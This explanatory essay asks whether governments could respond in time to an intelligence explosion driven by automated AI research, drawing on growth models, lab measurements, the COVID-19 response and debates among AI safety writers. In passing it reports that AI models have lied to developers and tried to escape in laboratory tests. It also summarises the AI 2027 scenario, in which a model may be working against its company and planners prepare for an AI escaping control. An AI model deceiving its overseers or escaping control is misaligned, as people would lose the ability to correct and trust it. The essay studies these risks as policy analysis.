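# Would governments respond competently to an intelligence explosion?

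## What an intelligence explosion would demand of a government

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems themselves, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about the possibility in 1966, and for half a century it interested mostly theorists. Governments now have a practical reason to think about it, because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use those models for much of the work of building the next ones. The acceleration could begin once most of that work is automated AI research, meaning research and engineering on AI that AI systems carry out with little human direction.

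Nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked a group of experts about it in July 2025. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, they disagreed about how likely it was, and some saw the use of AI for research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. CSET still concluded that automating AI research could bring major strategic surprise and that preparation should start at once. Governments take months or years to pass laws, hire inspectors and negotiate treaties. If AI made years' worth of progress in a few months, those measures could be out of date before they took effect.

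### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in detail. It was written by a group that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. In its account, a developer trains a model that can do some of the tasks of AI research, such as writing training code or running experiments. The developer runs many copies of the model on chips it already has, in effect adding a second research staff. The enlarged staff finds better algorithms, better training data and more efficient ways to run models. The developer uses these to build a successor, which starts on the same research almost at once. The successor can do more of the tasks, works faster and can run in more copies on the same computing power, so the next round of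 research begins with a larger staff.

Better chips could drive a similar loop, since AI already helps design them. But new chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build, while a software improvement can be used in further research almost immediately, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. A government that watched only for new factories or unusual chip orders could therefore miss a software-driven explosion.

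Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated staff. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which they widen to a range of 2 million to 200 million, while frontier developers employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a model good enough to replace an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models, which nobody can test until such a model exists.

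### Why progress might speed up, or fade

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so a larger staff does not guarantee faster progress. The returns to research effort, r, measure how many times the quality of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. If quality doubles once, r is 1; if it quadruples, r is 2. After full automation, research effort grows with software quality, so r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. If r is above 1, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the one before. At 1, the doublings come at a steady rate, and below 1 each takes longer than the last.

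In the underlying model, software quality A grows according to dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is research labour, λ measures how much additional labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If full automation makes E proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises with A only when λ exceeds β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

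The numbers come from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill for the research group Epoch AI, which compared the growth in published papers with the growth in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues use it for their central estimates of r, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the three fields, λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Training efficiency has lately doubled about every 4.5 months. If r held at these values and no other bottleneck appeared, the first nine doublings after full automation would take roughly 17 months. AI would then be advancing more than ten times as fast as it is now, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

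Both conditions are doubtful. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals around the estimates of r reach below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Ho and Whitfill themselves consider the evidence shaky. Counting papers misses ideas that one field borrows from another. The model also comes from the study of whole economies, where research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply them by orders of magnitude.

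Computing power, or compute, is probably the most serious friction. Researchers need it to test ideas, and a software-driven explosion would have to happen without much more of it. When Ho and Whitfill account for this with a standard formula that gives compute about two thirds of the weight in research, their estimates of r fall to a third of their earlier values, all below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite results from two versions of their model. Research labour can substitute for compute in one version, but not in the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Which version is right depends on whether experiments with small models predict what will work in large ones, and that cannot be determined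 from these data.

A compute bottleneck might also leave room for much faster progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through one formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That limit is still well above the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

Chan and colleagues list other factors that could slow progress. The supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028, although models can learn mathematics and coding from their own attempts once a program has checked them. Some research tasks may resist automation and delay the rest. Other steps take a long time, such as a frontier training run, which can last three months or more.

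Progress could still speed up sharply for a time if r were below 1, because, as Ho and Whitfill note, the parameter mainly describes the long run. In the short run, millions of automated researchers could bring a burst of progress before it slowed, and even a few months of this might be too fast for a legislature to respond.

### How far automation has come

Two leading developers have described their own AI research differently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On the six-level scale that Anthropic took from Epoch AI, Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises.

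According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI did in each, and a separate Claude model assigned a level of AI involvement. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but was fully autonomous in none of it.

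One reason for caution is that Anthropic's own model did the grading. A more basic reason is that the share of work automated doesn't measure how much faster the whole job gets done. If the tasks left to people are the slow ones, automating the others saves less time than the percentage implies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code. The company called it a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part.

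Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. On 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and how quickly they followed one another. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

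The two statements may be compatible. The report accompanied the first Gemini 4 model, and three more followed by 18 November, so Kavukcuoglu had later evidence to go on. But an official who wanted to know in early December whether Google's research was accelerating had a measurement from October showing that it was not, and Kavukcuoglu's judgement from November, without a measurement, that it was.

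METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The public cannot examine the basis for this judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

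*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speed-up at less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

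AI progress can speed up for reasons other than automation. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since spring 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater reliance on reinforcement learning. Automated research can hardly explain it, because AI's share of approved code at Anthropic was in the low single digits as late as January 2025. A doubling in the measured rate of progress is therefore weak evidence on its own that the feedback loop has started.

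In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. Based on a tentative extrapolation, they expect that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take people several months.

### Less time to decide

To show what such speeds would mean for leaders, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compresses the scientific, technological and political developments of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, an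 officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to persuade his captain not to launch a nuclear torpedo.

People would not speed up along with everything else, so officials would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it. If people did speed up, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difference with a second version of the experiment, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

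Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, later said he believed that if the group had had only twenty-four hours to decide, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". His concern was the quality of the decision, which can suffer under a short deadline even when a government meets it.

The comparison with 1962 has limits, because a tenfold speedup inside AI laboratories would not force governments to make every decision in a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments. Chan and colleagues add that AI may surpass people in narrow fields, such as cyber operations, long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond. The pressure would probably fall first on officials who deal with computer security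 and AI companies.

### The four steps of a response

A government would have to notice what is happening, decide what to do, carry out the decision, and correct the measure if it turns out to be wrong or out of date. Competence here means doing each of these in time and with the intended effect. A measure can be timely but ineffective, or well designed but late. For example, a ban on new data centres might take hold within days but do nothing to slow an explosion that runs on existing chips, while a licensing scheme designed for one generation of models might arrive after developers had replaced those models.

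To notice an intelligence explosion, a government would need information from inside AI companies, because developers often use a new model for their own research (internal deployment) before the public or a regulator sees it. Three public bodies do the work closest to this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models and studies their risks. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

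Tests of finished models don't show whether research inside a company is speeding up. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, covers models released by October 2025 and examines their cyber and other security-related capabilities. Judging whether research is speeding up requires the kind of evidence that METR saw but could not publish. Tests can also become too easy to measure a model's full ability. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

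A government would have to decide what to do without knowing whether an intelligence explosion had begun. On the evidence available in autumn 2026, an official could read a twofold speed-up at one company as the start of one or as the result of better training methods. A needless slowdown would delay medical and other benefits, but waiting for proof would also do harm, and more of it the faster AI progressed.

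Carrying out a decision takes state capacity, which depends on staff, money, information and legal powers. Even an order to pause automated research at one data centre requires someone with the authority to give it, engineers who can tell research from the work the same machines do for customers, and inspectors with enough access to see whether the company has complied. To correct the measure, the government must then notice what effects it has had.

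The response lag is the time between a development that calls for state action and the first measure that takes effect, so it spans the first three steps. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, a two-month lag would allow twenty months of progress at today's pace. To limit that to two months' worth, the government would have to complete all three steps in about six days. If the first measure didn't work as intended and the government needed another two months to find and fix the fault, the total would reach forty months of progress at today's pace.

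The timing of the lag also matters, because the pace climbs gradually in Chan and colleagues' calculation. In the first two months after full automation, software quality gets less than halfway to its first doubling. The pace takes about ten and a half months to reach a little over twice its starting value. In the last two of the 17 months, software quality doubles three times. A government that waited for unmistakable acceleration could spend more than half the period waiting, and then face the part in which each week of delay matters most. These figures are as uncertain as r, but any steadily accelerating process has the same shape.

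AI could shorten some of the work, since a model can summarise evidence or draft an order in minutes. It may do little to shorten tasks whose length depends on the law, on physical work or on other people's consent. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this rule as a possible reason why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. At a tenfold pace, AI would make five months of progress during a 15-day notice period. Hiring is also slow, because an agency has to interview candidates and check their backgrounds, and the person it chooses may owe an old employer several weeks' notice. A secure testing facility takes physical work to set up, because it needs a building and a power supply.

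Dangers may not face the same delays as the defences against them. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. Defenders are better placed in cybersecurity because software can find and repair flaws about as fast as other software can exploit them, although human procedures still slow defenders down. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare them before any explosion begins.

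## The view that governments will act too late or badly

Safeguards that take years to set up will only help if governments start on them early. Some AI safety researchers expect governments to start late or respond badly. Their main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic, for which most governments were unprepared despite years of expert warnings and recent experience with smaller outbreaks. An intelligence explosion would leave less time to respond and pose a less familiar danger.

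### COVID-19 as a rehearsal

Researchers call the passage from today's AI to far more powerful systems a takeoff. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even the four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19 per cent a year. Many people consider a slow takeoff safer because governments would have years of experience with weaker AI before they faced the most powerful kind.

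Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, questions whether institutions would respond well even to a slow takeoff in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She accepts that a slow takeoff should let institutions learn from experience, act on warning signs and reach a timely consensus that the problem is serious. But she argues that the pandemic gave them the same opportunities and most didn't use them.

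Governments had learned some lessons from SARS, but these did not carry over to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Safeguards developed for weaker AI might fail on stronger AI for a similar reason. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the epidemic spread in China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or build up testing. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed the virus as "just like the flu". To act in time, a government had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking panicked. Krakovna expects the same problem with AI, because people tend to dismiss each advance as not real AI.

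A follow-up to the essay adds cases from later in the pandemic. The UK delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas". Canada and the UK responded to Omicron fairly quickly by political standards, but they did so by banning travel when the variant was already spreading inside their borders, which experts knew would not work. Still, governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, so institutions may improve with practice, at least on dangers that resemble earlier ones.

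Krakovna concluded that without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* is somewhat more hopeful, concluding that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, though it is not safer in every respect.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but he expected a slow takeoff to allow several years for the important decisions. He also thought that developers could prevent failures in strong AI systems by studying failures in weak ones, whereas nobody can prevent every pandemic. Finally, he argued that COVID-19 had raised many new problems, such as a worldwide mask shortage. When another commenter objected that governments had also failed at familiar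 problems, Shah conceded that novelty did not explain the failure.

Another critic thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one. The virus went from irrelevance to global crisis within weeks, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna granted that the analogy was uncertain, but replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had come before COVID-19. She also doubted that visible effects would lead people to expect much stronger systems. For example, someone with a robot at home might conclude that the worries were overblown because the robot was not trying to take over the world.

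She then likened the world's readiness before 2020 to a slow takeoff, and its response during 2020 to a "medium" takeoff that lasts months. An intelligence explosion would also unfold over months, so the 2020 response is the closer parallel. The two-month lag that Shah thought tolerable could then be far too long. His reply is more convincing for the years before an explosion, when AI advances slowly enough for institutions to keep up.

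These comparisons also date from the middle of the crisis, as *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* points out. Krakovna published hers before any vaccine was available. Even then, Shah said that people had cut deaths to a fraction of what they might have been, which is evidence of a response that came late and failed to prevent much of the harm, rather than of no response at all.

### Soares's argument about warning events

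Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, made a more sweeping argument in 2022. Early in 2021 he had urged people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, to work on government policy on biological risks as practice for AI. An obvious target was gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or contagious in the laboratory. He reasoned that if campaigners couldn't get the world to ban it after a pandemic that had killed millions, they would not get agreement on AI. By 2022 there was no ban, and the research still received public funding.

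With the clarifications of a commenter who defended it, the argument has three premises:

1. Preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI is harder than anything governments have achieved.
2. The best that governments have done in the past would not be good enough, and the aftermath of COVID-19 gave no sign that advisers can make them do much better.
3. A warning event would not close the gap.

Soares concluded that people should place little hope in any plan that needs governments to act competently.

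There are good reasons to think AI is harder to govern than gain-of-function research. Soares argued that only a few researchers wanted those experiments to continue, whereas enormous economic interests favour AI and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that nuclear weapons were also easier to control, because not every country can mine uranium and few could build the centrifuges to enrich it. He added that bigger bombs did not make their owners richer, whereas AI could grow more profitable right up to an unknown point at which it became catastrophic. The narrow supply chain for advanced chips might give governments some of the control that uranium did, but that control would weaken if better software keeps reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

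The difficulty also depends on what governments must do. A worldwide halt to AI development would have few precedents, but inspecting companies and holding back unsafe products are routine in other industries. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, praises the US Federal Aviation Administration for keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agency can do this because investigators understand aircraft well enough to trace each crash to its cause. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, and nobody can say exactly what went wrong inside the model. If that is right, an AI regulator with ample staff and legal powers would still lack the knowledge that makes aviation rules work.

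The claim about past performance drew the most objections. One commenter listed cases in which governments had acted sensibly, or at least forcefully: fixing the Year 2000 computer bug, responding to the 11 September 2001 attacks, tracking asteroids, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. Soares's defender answered that AI was a harder problem than any of these. On this view, the pandemic mattered because it was probably the closest available test of whether advisers could get a government to perform far better than usual.

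But this was a weak test. The Biden administration's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the money was later dropped. According to one commenter, the advocates had enough influence to get the money onto the agenda but too little to defend it against competing interests. Another pointed out that campaigners outside effective altruism expect a major law to take six to ten years, and Soares had judged the results after less than two. A third, working in the UK, had found pandemic policy easy to influence. By August 2025, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, although countries had barely coordinated on it. A five-year delay would be far too long in an intelligence explosion, but the American shift suggests that a warning can have an effect after critics have judged it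 a failure.

### Why a warning might not help

Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from warning events, partly because clear warnings may never come. AI models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the world responded with "a collective shrug", partly because each case was contrived or rare. They expect better attempts to seem like old news until one succeeds. *Book Review*, a long post on the forum LessWrong assessing their book, mentions that they compare this to leaded petrol, which people kept using for a long time despite clear warning signs because nobody had definitive proof of the harm.

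They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. A superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter than people at every cognitive task, would not make a mistake that gave people a second chance, so a survivable disaster would probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI for defence.

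*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that shares this outlook, lists the conditions for a useful warning. The event must be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a workable policy must be ready. An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never learn that AI had played a part, especially if the culprit had spread the work over several accounts and models. The Maven Smart System, which processes battlefield data for the US military, has grown gradually over nine years to an estimated 80,000 users, and its success is more likely to attract new investment than to cause alarm.

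Attacks on infrastructure come closer to meeting the criteria. In 2021 criminals compromised the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was technically more sophisticated, but it cut off about 230,000 people for only a few hours and got little attention outside security circles. Disruption of daily life evidently mattered more than the attackers' skill. The post still predicts that most of the pressure after an AI-assisted attack would be for AI-assisted defence.

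One of these criteria requires a response to stop AI development. A government that answered an AI-assisted pandemic by screening DNA orders and building vaccine plants would fail it, even if those measures prevented the next attack. This standard makes sense for people who believe that only a halt can prevent extinction. Anyone who thinks the risk is lower, or worries more about misuse, will count more responses as competent. The checklist also tests for a single decisive event, though the post acknowledges that a series of smaller shocks and imperfect policies might add up to effective control.

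Officials' attention can also shift abruptly. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the response to the September 11 attacks as drastic but misdirected. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. They suggest that prepared politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. A shock can produce fast and forceful action, but whether that action fits the danger depends largely on the plans officials already have.

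*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes a similar point about individuals. Its author took the first sight of a talking computer as a warning, but only after years of thinking about what such a machine would mean. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that a public but survivable display of misaligned AI now looks more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, but that hardly anyone is working on how to respond to one.

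### What Yudkowsky and Soares ask of governments

The 2025 book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. It calls on governments to prevent this through an international treaty, and its supplement includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In 2022, a defender of Soares, who co-wrote the book, described him as placing more hope in companies than in governments. That view is compatible with calling for a treaty, since a person can think a treaty unlikely and still consider it the best chance available.

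Their view of politicians is also more hopeful than the one in the 2022 argument. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* collects statements of concern by American politicians of both parties, many from the summer of 2025, and names lack of understanding as the main obstacle. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that no government would have a reason to race ahead once it understood the danger. Even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war.

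The example is less reassuring than Yudkowsky and Soares intend, because North Korea built its weapons even though it refrained from using them, and they argue that building a superintelligence is the fatal step. Governments would also have to accept that extinction is close to certain. A government that put the risk at 10 per cent might still prefer to build superintelligence before a rival did.

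*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* calls restrictions on one research programme "a drop in the bucket" for states that already regulate so much and have banned chemical weapons. That may be true for a single state with jurisdiction over the companies concerned, but the difficulty is getting several rival states to impose the restrictions together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed proposal that builds on the book, acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

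### Whether the argument proves failure

Soares's premises, if true, show that success would be unprecedented, but not that governments will fail, since they may be able to do better than they have so far. To predict failure with confidence, one would need evidence that governments had tried as hard as they could to do something comparable and failed. Gain-of-function research doesn't provide that evidence, because most governments never tried to ban it. They may have not acted more because they disagreed with Soares about its importance, or hadn't thought about it, than because they were unable to.

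One commenter pointed out that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at another that is objectively easier, but still put the chance of sane government behaviour on AI at only about 10 per cent. Soares's defender accepted that unprecedented things sometimes happen and that small improvements could help. The two differed mainly over how much anyone's plans should depend on governments succeeding.

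The argument that governments will act too late is stronger than the argument that they will act incompetently. Krakovna's examples show that many governments waited while the evidence accumulated, and a government can make the same mistake with AI whether the problem turns out to be easy or hard.

### Forecasts and late recognition

Officials can act early only if they expect rapid AI progress, and many take their expectations from mainstream forecasters. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months.

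Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, made some of the errors he describes, even though he had expected fast progress. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. He expected faster progress than most, but AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous challenges in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

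Some forecasters would have given officials a much better picture than Todd's panel did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in one survey for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, 40 per cent, was almost exactly right. The respondents' one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters because AI may surpass people early in cyber operations.

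The statistics that governments usually watch would not have corrected the error. Todd and most other forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP or employment by this point. An official could have looked at growth and jobs, seen nothing unusual, and concluded that AI was developing slowly. Company revenue was more informative. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

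This is indirect evidence about governments, since Todd did not study officials and 18 months is a short record, but his explanation for his mistakes is relevant to officials too. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it makes forecasts too low whenever progress has sped up. Todd had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025, more than a year and a half after the pace changed. Chan and colleagues' calculation covers only 17 months in total. A much larger acceleration should be easier to recognise, but officials would have to recognise it within a few months to have most of that period left.

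## The view that governments will take control once alarmed

Several writers expect governments to respond forcefully to an intelligence explosion, even if officials recognise it late. In their view, governments leave a new technology to companies while it looks like ordinary business, and take control once it seems to threaten national security. If so, light regulation in calm times is a poor guide to what governments would do in an emergency.

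In *Crises reveal centralisation* (2023), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that people underestimate governments because they judge them by quiet periods, when companies change society with little interference and so seem strong compared with the state. But during the Second World War many governments put much of the economy under central control, and during COVID-19 many closed businesses and restricted people's movements. Schubert thinks that governments normally hold back largely because of liberal ideas about their proper role, which they set aside when security is at stake. He expects the US government to step in if it comes to see AI progress, at home or abroad, as a security threat.

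The pandemic is evidence both that governments act late, as Krakovna argued, and that they are powerful, as Schubert argues. Many governments that wasted the first weeks of 2020 imposed drastic restrictions soon afterwards. But the time for such action can be short. The British think tank Chatham House notes that rare, highly visible shocks, such as the financial crisis of 2007–08, can overcome resistance to reform, but only until attention moves elsewhere.

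### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert had earlier given a reason to distrust forecasts of government failure. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he argues that forecasters show "sleepwalk bias", meaning they too often assume people won't act to prevent a disaster they can see coming. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, and predictions of environmental collapse and of disaster from the Year 2000 computer bug. He thinks many of these catastrophes could have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent them.

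He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and forecasters confuse predictions (what they think will happen) with warnings (what will happen if nobody acts). A prediction of disaster may spur people to act more than a warning does, because people can dismiss a warning when they know that somebody will do something. If they then prevent the disaster, the prediction will have been false, so a forecast as gloomy as Soares's could be wrong and still do some good.

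Schubert's evidence for the bias is a set of examples rather than a count, and readers of his post gave examples of the opposite mistake. In 1914, for instance, diplomats had more than a month to prevent war and failed. One reader noted that a proper test would need a representative sample of past warnings, which would be hard to gather. Another suspected that many of the feared disasters would not have happened anyway, in which case nobody deserves credit for preventing them. Schubert claims only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. He allows that people who study existential risk may have overcome the bias, or even overcorrected for it.

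He also lists conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is hard to observe, or nobody can be sure that it will happen.
- Voters have more immediate concerns.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way of a joint response.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

An intelligence explosion could meet all five. It might last only months, begin inside companies and set rival states against each other. Schubert suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, may be a danger that is hard to observe. So even if forecasters are generally too pessimistic, they may not be in this case.

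### Aschenbrenner's government project

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would end up in charge of building superintelligence. He made the forecast in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected a change of belief, rather than an accident, to trigger the government's involvement. After a few more leaps in AI capability and public attention like those of 2023, it would become clear that AGI was close and that superintelligence would soon follow.

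In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the leading companies would then merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democratic countries would form a coalition. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a critical post, quotes his timetable, in which a few hundred core researchers move to a secure location by "late 26/27/28".

He thinks private control cannot last because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. In his view, a start-up is not equipped to run the country's most important defence project and cannot protect its discoveries from a determined foreign state. According to Axios' summary of the essays (2024), he expected key breakthroughs to leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a national project might work, treats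 espionage as an equally serious threat and calls all the leading American laboratories "almost certainly" penetrated. It also warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

The critical post finds Aschenbrenner's premises about AI believable but argues that a government takeover need not follow from them. A government could instead guard the companies' secrets and buy their best models without running the research. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* doubts that the Manhattan Project is a good model and asks whether AGI will need data centres costing $100 billion or more. A huge construction programme suits state direction, but there is less reason for one if better software makes such data centres unnecessary.

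His trigger also assumes that the people with power will all come to believe the same thing at about the same time. In the comments on *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a forum post, one reader argued that officials could not know AGI was coming, because a government that took the companies' statements seriously would already have nationalised or banned the work. Another replied that a government is too large and incoherent to know anything so complicated, since some teams may understand the situation well and others hardly at all.

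### How officials respond in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes in detail how officials might become alarmed. Daniel Kokotajlo, also a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors after about 25 tabletop exercises. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that leads its rivals by several months and automates its own research.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's model Agent-2 triples the speed of the company's algorithmic progress in January 2027. The company keeps the model for internal use, and only about 50 officials know what it can do. In February OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI). It wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, the only part of the government that could still stop it. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland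 describe Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to stop the company.

In the AI 2027 scenario, officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. Somebody mentions nationalisation, but advisers from the technology industry talk the President out of it, and he only adds security requirements to a defence contract. China steals the model before the requirements can help. The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on its Chinese rival, but OpenBrain still runs the research.

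By August, AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 25 times faster, and the White House accepts that an intelligence explosion is under way. It draws up plans to take computing power from other American companies and to bomb Chinese data centres. A much smaller group plans for an AI that escapes human control. In October someone leaks a memo warning that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company, and the government responds by setting up a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain.

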